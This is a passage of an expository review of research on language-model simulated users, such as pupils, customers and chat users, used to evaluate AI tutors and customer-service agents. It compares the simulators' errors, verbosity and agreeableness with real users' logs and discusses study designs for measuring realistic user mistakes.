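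For instance, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, the difference between the largest and smallest numbers. A pupil who answers 17 may think the range is the largest number. A model that works from this belief should also answer 17, so this explanation of the mistake passes the check. A vaguer explanation, such as "doesn't know how to calculate a range", could lead to many answers and would probably fail.

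After training on such examples, a small Llama model gave the answer that fitted a stated misconception 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. The check had a larger effect on the wrong answers that the model invented, raising the share that matched wrong options written by teachers from 22.6% to 37.1%. Teachers' options are a good guide to what pupils might answer, but they don't show how often pupils give each answer. The method also doesn't test whether a simulated pupil keeps the misconception after feedback. Ross and Andreas suggest that the method could improve simulated users outside education, but they didn't try this.

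HACHIMI-II, by Jiang and colleagues, needs no training. It has the model predict, in the third person, what a particular pupil will do next, including whether the pupil will make an error, at which step and why, rather than play the pupil. The model can therefore use its knowledge of the correct method to work out where the pupil will go wrong, instead of having to suppress that knowledge. A fixed set of rules turns the prediction into instructions for the reply, such as "one concrete error at this step, in one sentence".

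This version reproduced 31.5% of real errors in one set of tutoring chats and 56.5% in the other, compared with at most 17.2% and 11.0% for the prompted pupils. An error counted as reproduced if it matched the real one in three broad categories, which is easier than making exactly the same error. In the second set, it also made many errors that the real pupils hadn't. Only about a quarter of its errors in that set matched a real one, compared with over a third for the best prompted pupil (calculated from the published scores).

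*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a separate simulator for each of 60 learners of chess, English or maths. Each simulator starts as a small model trained on many people's records, which is then adapted to one person. The simulators chose the same chess move as the real player 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 given a description of the player. In maths, they chose the pupil's actual answer 63.8% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (61.2%).

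Yang and colleagues also measure responsiveness, which is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. Their simulators did so 91.8% of the time in maths, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.4. But a simulated pupil that corrected itself after every message, whatever the tutor wrote, would get a perfect score. The measure therefore can't detect the fault that Do and colleagues found, and simulators with that fault might even score higher.

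Do and colleagues trained simulators to avoid that fault, using examples in which pupils change their answers only after targeted feedback. This raised Qwen3 4B's selective flip score by 0.56 on arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a broader set of maths questions. However, another language model wrote the examples to fit the researchers' idea of a faithful pupil, so the results show that models can learn to react selectively, but not that they then react as real pupils do.

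### A customer who thinks the order has shipped

Simulated pupils who are too easy to correct make tutors look better than they are. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of AI tutors by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), lists competence leakage among several simulator faults that have this effect, either by making the learner easier to teach or by rewarding behaviour the simulator happens to favour.

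The same could happen with customers. Suppose Dana Whitfield no longer wants a desk lamp she has just ordered. She received a dispatch email for another order and thinks it means the lamp has shipped, so she asks to return it. The lamp is still in the warehouse, so the correct outcome is a cancellation.

Suppose one agent asks Dana, "Are you sure it has shipped?", while another looks up both orders and explains which one the email was about. A simulated Dana who gives up her belief at the first question will accept a cancellation from either agent. The real Dana has an email that seems to prove her right, so she might well insist on a return until someone explains the mix-up.

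Suppose the simulated Dana gives way as often as GPT-OSS 120B did, 93% of the time when one agent only questions her and 96% when another explains. If the task succeeds whenever she gives way, the agents' success rates will differ by 3 points. If real customers gave way 30% and 80% of the time (figures invented for this example), the true difference would be 50 points. The simulation would overstate the first agent's ability to correct customers by 63 points and give the developer little reason to choose the second.

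This is an inference from simulated pupils, since none of these studies tested agents that serve customers. It is considerably weakened by the fact that a model playing a pupil can calculate 82 − 25, but a model playing Dana can't determine whether her lamp has shipped unless the task instruction reveals it, for example by stating that she "wrongly believes" it has. A designer could instead write that she received a dispatch email for the lamp. The model would then have no correct answer to revert to, though it might still abandon Dana's belief because of a tendency to agree. The comparison with pupils is closer when the belief concerns something the model learned in training, such as whether a phone can make ordinary calls in airplane mode.

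Customers also have less reason than pupils to defer to the person correcting them, and sometimes the customer is right. If the agent has misread the order, a simulated customer who gives in too easily will accept the wrong outcome, and the agent may fail a task that a more stubborn customer would have saved. Giving in too easily therefore inflates the agent's score only when its corrections are right. Many of customers' false beliefs also concern a single fact they can check on a tracking page, so real customers may change their minds more easily than pupils with a deep-rooted misconception.

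A direct test would give people and simulated users the same false belief and vary only the agent's reply. Participants should form the belief themselves, for example by reading a misleading email, because people told to pretend may drop it as easily as a model does. The agent would then either question the belief, offer irrelevant information, present evidence that disproves the belief, or make a false correction. Only some simulated users would have the truth in their instructions, to separate the effect of leaked knowledge from that of agreeableness. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 50% of users giving up the belief, the study would need about 90 people for each kind of reply. Researchers would also need to run complete conversations with several agents to find out whether the agents that are best at correcting simulated customers are also best at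 correcting people.

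## Simulated conversations against records of deployed agents

A company that already runs an agent can compare simulated customers with the real customers in its logs. Each of them had a real order, bank card or project, and would lose time or money if the agent failed. The logs therefore show how often customers actually make mistakes, which role-playing participants can't show.

### What a log leaves out

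A log doesn't record what the user wanted. If Dana Whitfield approves the return of the wrong lamp, the shop could discover the mistake only by linking the chat to a later event, such as a desk lamp arriving at the warehouse. Short replies are also hard to interpret. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes a session in which an agent explained that it couldn't deliver the calling app a user had asked for, and the user answered "ok". The user may have accepted the explanation or given up.

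Working out a user's intent after a session also introduces errors. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each session into a profile of the user's goal, requirements and style. One user wanted accurate speech models that would run without a graphics card. The agent picked two models, and the profile listed both as the user's requirements. A simulated user with that profile might reject a good alternative.

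Logs also show each user with only one agent. If a new agent asks a question that the old one never asked, the log contains no answer. Researchers can deal with this by comparing real and simulated users as groups, or by building a simulated user from each session and letting it talk to the new agent. Group comparisons are simpler, but differences between the agents can distort them.

### Six times as many words

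In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared groups of real and simulated conversations with an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. For each of four deployed versions of the agent, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator from Guardrails AI. Fourteen of the sixteen authors work for Nubank and two for Guardrails AI, so both companies have an interest in a favourable result, but the figures on length are unfavourable.

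| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| At most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of messages | 3 | 6 |
| At most 2 messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| At least 6 messages | 24.0% | 55.0% |

By median, simulated customers sent twice as many messages as real customers and wrote about three times as many words in each. A quarter of the simulated customers reached the limit of eight messages, so the gap would probably have been wider without it. Nubank had set aside another 4,000 real conversations for configuring the simulators, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the difference.

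Among real customers, 24.3% sent only one message. Presumably some got what they needed and others gave up. If an agent opens with a question, these customers never answer it, which rarely happens with a talkative simulator.

Alcobaça and colleagues compared the content of the conversations using an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. On average, the simulated conversations were closer to the real ones about card deliveries than real conversations about other topics were. This test is easy to pass, since passing mainly shows that the simulated customers talked about card deliveries. A simpler simulator, GPT-5.6 Sol with an ordinary prompt, also passed.

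In a harder test, seven of the bank's experts read 100 conversations, half of them simulated. They correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones. The other 15 simulated conversations passed as real.

### Sorting users into 500 kinds of behaviour

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, looked more closely at what simulated users do differently. They tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks against WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with a chatbot. For each type of task, they used 5,000 real conversations and proceeded as follows:

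1. A language model reads a real conversation and writes down the user's goal.
2. The simulator receives this goal and holds a new conversation with an assistant, always Qwen3.5-122B.
3. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, real or simulated. The description covers requests, reactions to answers, background information, style and the function of each message, such as informing or agreeing.
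4. An embedding model converts the descriptions into numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts them all into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
5. For each group c, the researchers calculate the share of real conversations that fall into it, P(c), and the share of simulated ones, Q(c).

They then compare the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c),

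divergence = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c))

The divergence is 0 if real and simulated users fall into every group equally often, and it grows as those frequencies differ more. The third step matters because a simulated conversation has the same topic as the real one, which made every simulator look good when Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text. As a check on the groups, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from the same group, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

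Two groups of real people with similar goals also differ slightly, so the first row below shows the smallest gap one could reasonably expect.

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from people as people were from one another, and on writing, about twenty times as far. UserLM-8b has an unfair advantage because its training data overlap with the test data.

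Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. WildChat's users talked to older ChatGPT models, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People who receive worse answers have more to complain about, whatever their temperament. The comparison between two groups of people doesn't correct for this, since both groups used the older models.

Mehri and colleagues identified the missing behaviours for only one simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks. They searched for distinctive words in the descriptions from groups where real users predominated. The simulator rarely produced terse messages, blunt commands or businesslike exchanges without small talk. It offered thanks, praise, greetings and farewells too often. But it reproduced some useful behaviour well, including asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors.

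### From chatbots to agents with tools

WildChat's users wanted text or code from a chatbot that had no orders to change and no returns policy to follow. If they described a programming problem wrongly, the mistake couldn't lead the chatbot to refund the wrong item. The finding about terse messages probably carries over to customer service, since Nubank's customers were terse as well. But the size of the gap nearly doubled between coding and writing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so neither figure is a good estimate for refunds.

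A company could apply the same method to its own logs, but it would also have to record whether the information users provide is accurate. The descriptions cover only what kind of information a user provides and when, so the method would probably put Dana's wrong order number in the same group as the right one.

### Ten ways to spoil a simulated user

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, of UCLA and the company Arena, used logs closer to those of tool-using agents. People had worked with agents over many messages to make web apps, games, graphics and other files. Their simulated user starts from the real user's opening message and a profile of that person, then reacts to whatever the new agent produces.

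They propose that such users should meet three requirements. Conversations with them should lead to the same ranking of agents as conversations with real users. As a group, they should behave like real users, for example in how early they state requirements and how they react to errors. Each one should also keep the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents, because a group of simulated users could complain as often as people do but about the wrong things.

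To test whether existing evaluation methods detect violations, the researchers degraded simulated users in ten ways. They ran each session twice with the same agent, once with the normal user and once with the degraded one, and checked whether the degraded version got a reliably lower score. The table shows how many of four earlier methods detected each change.

| Change to the simulated user | Detected by (of 4) |
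|---|---|
| Favours one agent | 0 |
| Approves broken work | 1 |
| Stops early | 1 |
| Pursues a different goal | 1 |
| Drops all firm requirements | 1 |
| Writes in a different style | 2 |
| Switches to another language | 2 |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | 3 |
| States every requirement at the start | 3 |
| Helps to debug the agent's work | 3 |

The last three changes came from the team's analysis of 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 simulated ones. In one session, a gamer complained that an on-screen overlay was "not updating". The unspoiled simulated version named the faulty file and explained how to correct the code. In another, a user building a housing website chose its name in the third message, while the simulated user gave the name, the programming tools and the hosting plan in its first answer. The profile summarises the whole session, so the simulator starts with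 decisions the person made only later.

The profile also causes persistent dissatisfaction. If the original agent's failures annoyed the real user, the profile may present that annoyance as a character trait. The simulated user then keeps complaining even when the agent being tested does everything right, which lowers that agent's score.

Most of the other changes reproduce faults from earlier research, and the change of language was meant to be easy to catch. The User-Sim Index from the comparison with 451 people detected none of the ten changes. However, the researchers tested only its combined behavioural score, while they gave each of the other methods several chances to detect a change.

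Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten changes. This test was easy to pass, because a change counted as detected if any single measure caught it, and the team designed the measures with these faults in mind. On individual conversations, their best measure for each change rated the unaltered user better in only 53–75% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

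The most worrying fault in a simulated user, for agent testing, is approving broken work. In at least 99% of random samples, VISTA, an earlier method, gave higher scores to groups of users with this fault, perhaps because an agreeable user rarely contradicts its profile. The new measure of users' actions detected the fault when every user had it, but not when half of them did. A simulator that approves broken work in half of its conversations could therefore still score well.

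Stopping early even improved the new scores for group behaviour, because the ordinary simulated users talked for longer than people and cutting them short made their conversations look more human. Human raters also had trouble recognising the faults, which suggests that reading transcripts is not a reliable way to catch them. When raters compared spoiled and unspoiled conversations, they identified the spoiled one only 56% of the time, with half credit for "unsure".

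### "Perfect" for the files and for the prompts

An unspoiled simulated user also gave almost the same approval to very different work. The real user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, description and banner. In two simulated sessions with the same profile, both agents found that their image-generation tool didn't work. One drew the logo and banner in code and delivered two image files. The other delivered no images, only prompts the user could paste into another image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

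The second reply also asked for details the user could "use directly", so the approval may not have been final. But scoring agents by users' reactions would still count it in the agent's favour, even though the agent hadn't made the logo and the simulated user was wrong to accept the work. Real users sometimes accept missing work too, but one example can't show whether they do so as often as simulated users.

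The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 people. Five of the simulators appear below, with scores out of 100 for each requirement.

| Simulated user | Ranking agents | Group behaviour | Likeness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
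| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The team's profile-based users came first on the two measures of behaviour, but the simulator from SimulatorArena, an earlier evaluation project, came closest to real users' ranking of the agents. It put 30 of the 36 possible pairs among nine agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the Claude Sonnet 5 version. A difference of four pairs is too small to establish that it is better. The real users' ranking is also an estimate, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred their satisfaction from their messages.

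### The right order with the wrong failure rates

Developers often need to know only which of two agents is better. A simulator can answer that correctly even if both failure rates are wrong. Suppose agents A and B have true failure rates p_A and p_B, and the simulator's estimates are off by e_A and e_B. The difference in simulation is then

(p_A − p_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If the simulator lowers both agents' scores by 10 points, the difference between their scores is still correct. The simulator ranks the agents in the wrong order only if its errors favor the worse agent by more than the true difference between the two.

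Nubank's four versions show both outcomes. GPT-4.1 mini judged every real and simulated conversation on five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The scores are the average share of criteria failed.

| Version | Real customers | Simulated customers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | −0.077 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | +0.119 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | −0.025 |
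| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | +0.006 |

Version 4 did best and version 2 did worst with both real and simulated customers. But version 3 beat version 1 by 0.045 with real customers, while version 1 beat version 3 by 0.007 with simulated ones. The simulator also exaggerated the increase in failures from version 1 to version 2, which was 0.029 with real customers and 0.225 with simulated ones, almost eight times as much. No fixed correction would repair the simulator's scores, because some were too high and others too low.

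Alcobaça and colleagues describe the agreement between the two sets of scores as high, but with only four versions, a random order would match the real one at least this well one time in six. The simpler simulator did worse and ranked version 4 last. Both sets of scores also depend on the same judge model, so any failure it doesn't detect is missing from both.

The bank used simulation to screen new agents before trying them on customers. In one live test, a model chosen this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This is good evidence that screening can find an improvement, but it doesn't show whether screening also ruled out a better candidate, because rejected candidates were never tried on customers.

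### When a simulator decides who serves customers

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, a food-delivery service that the Chinese company Meituan runs in seven regions, gives its simulator a formal role in deciding which model versions reach customers. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own. The smaller model learns mainly from failures in real conversations, which an external language model finds and reviews. Each new version is then tested on 559 simulated cases, and it can go on to a trial with real customers only if its combined score is at least as good as that of the version in use. Faults in the simulator can therefore affect customers even if they never enter the training data, because they can change which version customers get.

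The simulated customer starts with a goal and limited knowledge. For example, it can dispute a delivery only after learning from the agent or a message on its screen that the order arrived. This sensibly protects against leaks. But a program generates the cases from the company's policy, one for each situation in which the policy calls for a different decision. The test therefore covers problems the company foresaw, but customers also make mistakes that no rule covers.

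The combined score averages the share of cases passed and the share of simulated conversations without a confirmed fault. The last column below compares real customers' satisfaction with that of GPT-5.4's customers over the same period.

| Version | Cases passed | Combined score | Satisfaction v. GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 93.3 | −4.6 |
| 1 | 93.1% | 94.4 | −8.0 |
| 2 | 94.6% | 94.9 | −4.9 |
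| 3 | 95.3% | 95.4 | −3.1 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 95.5 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 94.1% | 96.1 | +1.7 |

The share of cases passed orders 9 of the 15 pairs of versions the same way customer satisfaction does, which is hardly better than chance. The combined score matches on 13, so reading the simulated conversations for faults added useful information. This evidence is weak because few customers leave ratings, so the satisfaction figure for version 0 alone has a margin of error of about 4 points, and because the company also changed the software around the model between versions.

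GPT-5.4 passed 96.8% of the cases, more than any version of the new model, yet customers were about equally satisfied with versions 4 and 5. Jiang, Lei and colleagues say that simulation results don't extend to customer satisfaction in real traffic, so they require the live trial.

The company's logs could help show whether its simulated customers make the same mistakes as real ones, but its review process has no category for a customer's own mistake. The process attributes each confirmed failure to the model, the policy or prompt, a tool, the review itself or the infrastructure. Nubank's five criteria likewise apply only to the agent. Of the work described so far, the analysis of 16,596 production sessions comes closest to a count of user errors in the logs of deployed agents, but it includes only mismatches that the user later revealed.

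## Attempts to make simulated users err as people do

Researchers have tried to make simulated users more humanlike by rewriting their prompts, retraining the models behind them, and adjusting the models' internal calculations as they write. Most tested whether the simulated users sound or behave like people, but few tested whether they make the kinds of mistakes people make.

### Instructions drawn from real chats

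The persona prompt that failed in the comparison with 451 people was a list of human traits hand-written by researchers. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its instructions from real people's chat logs. GPT-4o read WildChat conversations from about 7,300 people and wrote up to 15 instructions for each person, with examples from that person's messages. One instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people". The examples indicate how strong each habit is, which the simulator could otherwise exaggerate.

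The researchers tested these profiles by having GPT-4o replay 600 real conversations as the user, once with only the person's goal and once with the profile as well. They first removed any examples that came from the conversation being replayed. A judge model, also GPT-4o, then decided whether the simulated user matched the real one on each of five aspects of behaviour.

| Aspect | Goal only | With profile |
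|---|---|---|
| Manner and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language, including typos | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Sharing of information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order of requests | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge nearly always matched, with or without a profile. Adding a profile raised the average match rate for the other four aspects from 6.9% to 33.3%. Language remained the hardest aspect to match, even though the prompt included an instruction not to clean up messy writing.

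This is mainly a test of style, and the five aspects include only one kind of user error, typos. The later tests with τ-bench were also limited to style. The task instruction determined what the user said and the profile determined only how they said it, so a profile gave the user no reason to send a wrong order number.

Style alone still caused some failures. One terse simulated traveller was supposed to name two reservations to cancel, but wrote only "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer could easily write the same thing. Another traveller was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When given a hesitant profile, it agreed to the cancellation at the first attempt. This was a simulator error, because the hesitant style overrode the task.

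Zhu and colleagues report that user profiles lowered a GPT-4.1 agent's success by an average of 3.2 points in airline tasks and 3.5 in retail, which they describe as realistic friction. But the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3 depending on the simulator model and domain, and just giving the tasks different profiles changed the airline results by 8 points on average. With so much variation across only six simulators, the true average effect could be zero.

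### Models that overact

τ-bench's own task instructions contain some hand-written directions about behaviour, such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded to this one with stage directions, including "\*sobbing\*", while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." Zhu and colleagues call the exaggeration directive amplification. When they removed such directions, GPT-5-mini's rate of frustrated wording fell from 16.7% to 2.1%, and its average message shrank from 1,218 characters to 514.

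The agent's retail success also rose with all six simulators, from an average of 61.4% to 68.4%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the stage directions had made the tasks artificially difficult. The directions do look artificial, but the tests involved no people, so the results don't show how much harder an upset customer should be to serve.

Scripted mistakes could have the same problem. If a prompt describes a customer who sometimes mixes up order numbers, one model may never make that mistake and another may make it in every message.

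### Learning what separates people from simulators

Kantharuban and Mueller built CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), which learns how a real user differs from language models and from other people. At selected points in a real conversation, four language models write what they would have said in the user's place. Another model compares these replies with the real message, compares the user with five other people, and writes instructions that describe the differences. For example, if the user answers the agent's previous question instead of its latest one at least twice in a conversation, the instructions must mention it.

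CUE learns from about 170,000 conversations how to compress a conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers and how to turn such a list into instructions. Another component generates new lists, which yield simulated users who resemble those in the data without copying any one of them. The instructions go into an ordinary prompt with eight examples from similar conversations, so any language model can play the user.

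Kantharuban and Mueller tested outcomes as well as style. For their conversations between people and a GPT-5.2 agent, they measured how much each simulator differed from people in the agent's success rate and in the share of failures the user caused. The table gives these gaps in percentage points for two models playing the user.

| Instructions to the simulator | User's share of failures, GPT-5.4 Mini | User's share of failures, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Success rate, GPT-5.4 Mini | Success rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
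|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 8 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | 32 | 67 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 44 | 62 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 10 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

People caused about 21% of the failures, so the 62-point gap means that RealUserSim's users caused about 83%. That share is far too large, whereas the share caused by simulated users in the four-country study was too small. RealUserSim's personas made its users worse stand-ins for people, even though a judge model found them harder to tell from people than users with no persona.

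The comparison puts RealUserSim at some disadvantage because it replayed conversations without its examples, which may have made it exaggerate. But its gaps were still 38 and 63 points when profiles were drawn at random.

CUE came much closer, although with GPT-5.4 Mini the ordinary simulator did about as well. But CUE was poor at reproducing which failures were the user's fault. It scored between 0.31 and 0.38 at matching the cause of individual failures, where 1 is perfect and always attributing failures to the agent would score nearly 0.3.

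This is the closest any of these methods came to a test of realistic errors, but it counts user-caused failures without sorting them by type. CUE's instructions may also leave out some important errors, because a filter meant to exclude task-specific details rejects instructions containing terms associated with identifiers, products or addresses. The filter would probably reject an instruction that describes a tendency to mix up order numbers.

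### Training a model to write the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM to write the user's half of a conversation, whereas chat models learn to write the assistant's. They started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained as an assistant, and used 343,951 WildChat conversations. The model learned to produce each user message from what came before it and, after the last one, a signal that the conversation was over.

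The model also received a summary of the user's goal without the details. Without a goal, nobody could direct it to a particular task, and when it was given the full goal, it just repeated the text.

UserLM writes much more like a person than a prompted assistant does. A detector of AI-written text gave its opening messages an average 80% probability of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. UserLM also kept to its original goal about 95% of the time when the assistant suggested a different subject, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

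Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did, and they consider the lower score a more realistic estimate. But no people did these tasks for comparison, and some of the drop may come from simulator errors. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in its instructions, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also made demands that weren't in the instructions far more often, scoring 43.8% on a measure of this, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. One such demand was that a function "should be named 'rabbit'". People add requirements too, but an assistant that obeys this one could fail an automatic check that expects another name.

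Kantharuban and Mueller's results support this doubt. When UserLM played the customer, the share of failures caused by the user differed by 54 percentage points from the figure for human customers, and the agent's success rate differed by 39 points.

Training can make simulated users even harder to recognise. *TRACER* (2026) showed annotators pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which user was human. Annotators were right 49.5% of the time for its trained simulator, no better than guessing, and more than 98% of the time for general-purpose models. Annotators can notice when a simulated user makes no typos or writes overly neat sentences, but they are much less likely to notice when it makes no false statements, because they usually can't tell whether an order number in a chat is the right one.

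Mehri and colleagues tried combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour, which they describe as an initial step towards matching the variety of real users. A pair can cover more kinds of behaviour than either simulator alone, but it can't produce errors that neither simulator makes.

### Choosing what each message does

A simulated user's message can sound realistic and still be the wrong response to the agent. If the agent's answer breaks one of the user's conditions, for example, the user might object or accept it anyway. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester choose the type of response. Its simulator, UserIDA, receives one of six instructions before each message: start a new request, amend the current one, supply information, correct the assistant, set the tone or format, or accept. The model then chooses the words and details.

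It first learns from real messages that another model has labelled with these six functions. In a second stage, it writes four candidate messages at a time and receives a reward for each. The reward starts from a quality score, based mainly on similarity to what the real user wrote. A fluent message with the wrong function could outscore a clumsier one with the right function, so the method subtracts a penalty from every wrong-function message in the group:

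penalty = max(0, best wrong score − worst right score + margin)

Suppose the two right-function messages score 0.50 and 0.62, a wrong one scores 0.70, and the margin is 0.10. The penalty is 0.30, which lowers the wrong message's score to 0.40, below both of the others.

UserIDA's messages had the requested function 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o given the same instructions and some examples. In controlled conversations, the share in which every message was right rose from 13% to 58%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the model that judged the final messages had also labelled the training data and checked functions during training.

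The method lets a tester choose what a message does, such as supply information, but not whether its content is true. None of the six functions would make the simulated Dana Whitfield give a wrong order number. The tester can already produce one important error, however, by making Dana accept when the agent wrongly proposes to return the floor lamp. Leaving out every instruction to correct the agent would then produce an inattentive customer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this use.

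### Turning up impatience inside the model

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, produce traits such as impatience, scepticism and incoherence by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to choosing each word. This kind of steering relies on finding a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. One common way is to compare the model's activations on patient and impatient messages and take the average difference. If h is the model's activation at some point and v is the direction for impatience, the simulator continues with

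h′ = h + αv

When α is 0, the model behaves as usual, and larger values should make it more impatient. The tester can therefore adjust impatience by changing α, whereas the effect of a phrase such as "extremely distraught" depends on how a model interprets it. However, the tester needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't normally provide for proprietary models.

He and colleagues report that small shifts in these traits can sharply reduce agents' performance. This shows that agents are sensitive to the traits, but not that the steered users err as people do. Of the three traits, incoherence is the closest to a user error, because an incoherent customer may contradict an earlier message. However, steering controls only the strength of the trait, not which fact the customer gets wrong. Xie and colleagues audited τ-Trait, a benchmark that grew out of this method, and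 found that steered users can also break the task.

A trait can also affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) studied simulated users of film and music recommenders whose prompts made them more or less active. Inactive users often left while there were still items they would have liked. Active users kept browsing poor recommendations and reported greater satisfaction, so their ratings reflected the trait more than the recommender. That study used prompts, but an impatience dial could cause a similar problem if it also made customers stop reading the agent's summaries, because the tester would then be measuring impatience and inattention together.

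### A good agent and a deliberately bad one

All of these methods could reproduce how people behaved in old conversations without predicting how they would treat a new agent, which is what developers need. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest test of that prediction so far. In this Google study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, as if for themselves. About four-fifths of the tasks used a good assistant, and the rest used one that subtly misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and had a degraded search function. Participants didn't know there were two assistants.

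After each task, participants went back through the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. Their average frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, and their average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the good one. They also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators based on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, with an instruction to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at each turn. The third was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the main test, the second and third could learn only from conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one.

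Both became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The simulator with only a prompt mostly stayed polite and patient, as Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in Google's shorter account of the work. The researchers also tried the reverse, from bad to good, with the second simulator and got a consistent result.

None of the simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations gave them an average 0.4% probability of being human. Even a simple program using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A simulator can therefore react to a bad agent in roughly the right way and still be identifiable by its wording.

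The simulated users' reactions only roughly matched people's. Most measures still differed detectably, while separate groups of people didn't differ from one another. A language model estimated the frustration in both human and simulated conversations, but its estimates agreed only weakly with what participants said they had felt, and outside human raters did no better. The test therefore shows that simulated users displayed frustration in similar circumstances, which is probably enough for testing a chat agent that sees only the text. The bad assistant was also bad in only one way, and it sold the same clothes as the good one.

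ConvApparel didn't measure user errors. Its users were shopping for things they might like, such as a jacket, so they had no order number to get wrong, and there was no record of right answers to check what they said against.

### Adapting the test to mistakes

The same design could work for errors if participants had facts to get wrong. Participants could receive Dana's inbox, with emails about both lamps, and look up the order number themselves. One agent would read back what the order contains before acting, and the other would act on the first number it received. Researchers would build a simulator from conversations with the first agent, give it the same inbox, and have it talk to the second agent.

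Let H₁ and H₂ be the shares of wrong numbers that people correct in time with each agent, and S₁ and S₂ the same shares for the simulator. The error in the predicted change is

(S₂ − S₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

Suppose people correct 80% of wrong numbers with the first agent and 30% with the second, while the simulator corrects 80% and 75%. The simulator matches people on the agent it learned from, but it predicts a drop of 5 percentage points when the true drop is 50. It has learned that people correct themselves, but not that hearing the order read back prompts them to.

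Researchers would also have to compare how often each kind of error occurs, including forgotten requests and wrongly approved changes. Errors are uncommon, so the study would need to be large. If one participant in ten gave a wrong number, 500 conversations with each agent would yield about 50 such errors, and the margin of error on the 30% figure would be about 13 points. A study of that size is feasible, since ConvApparel collected 4,146 conversations, roughly 800 of them with the bad assistant.

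### Free enough to err, controlled enough to score

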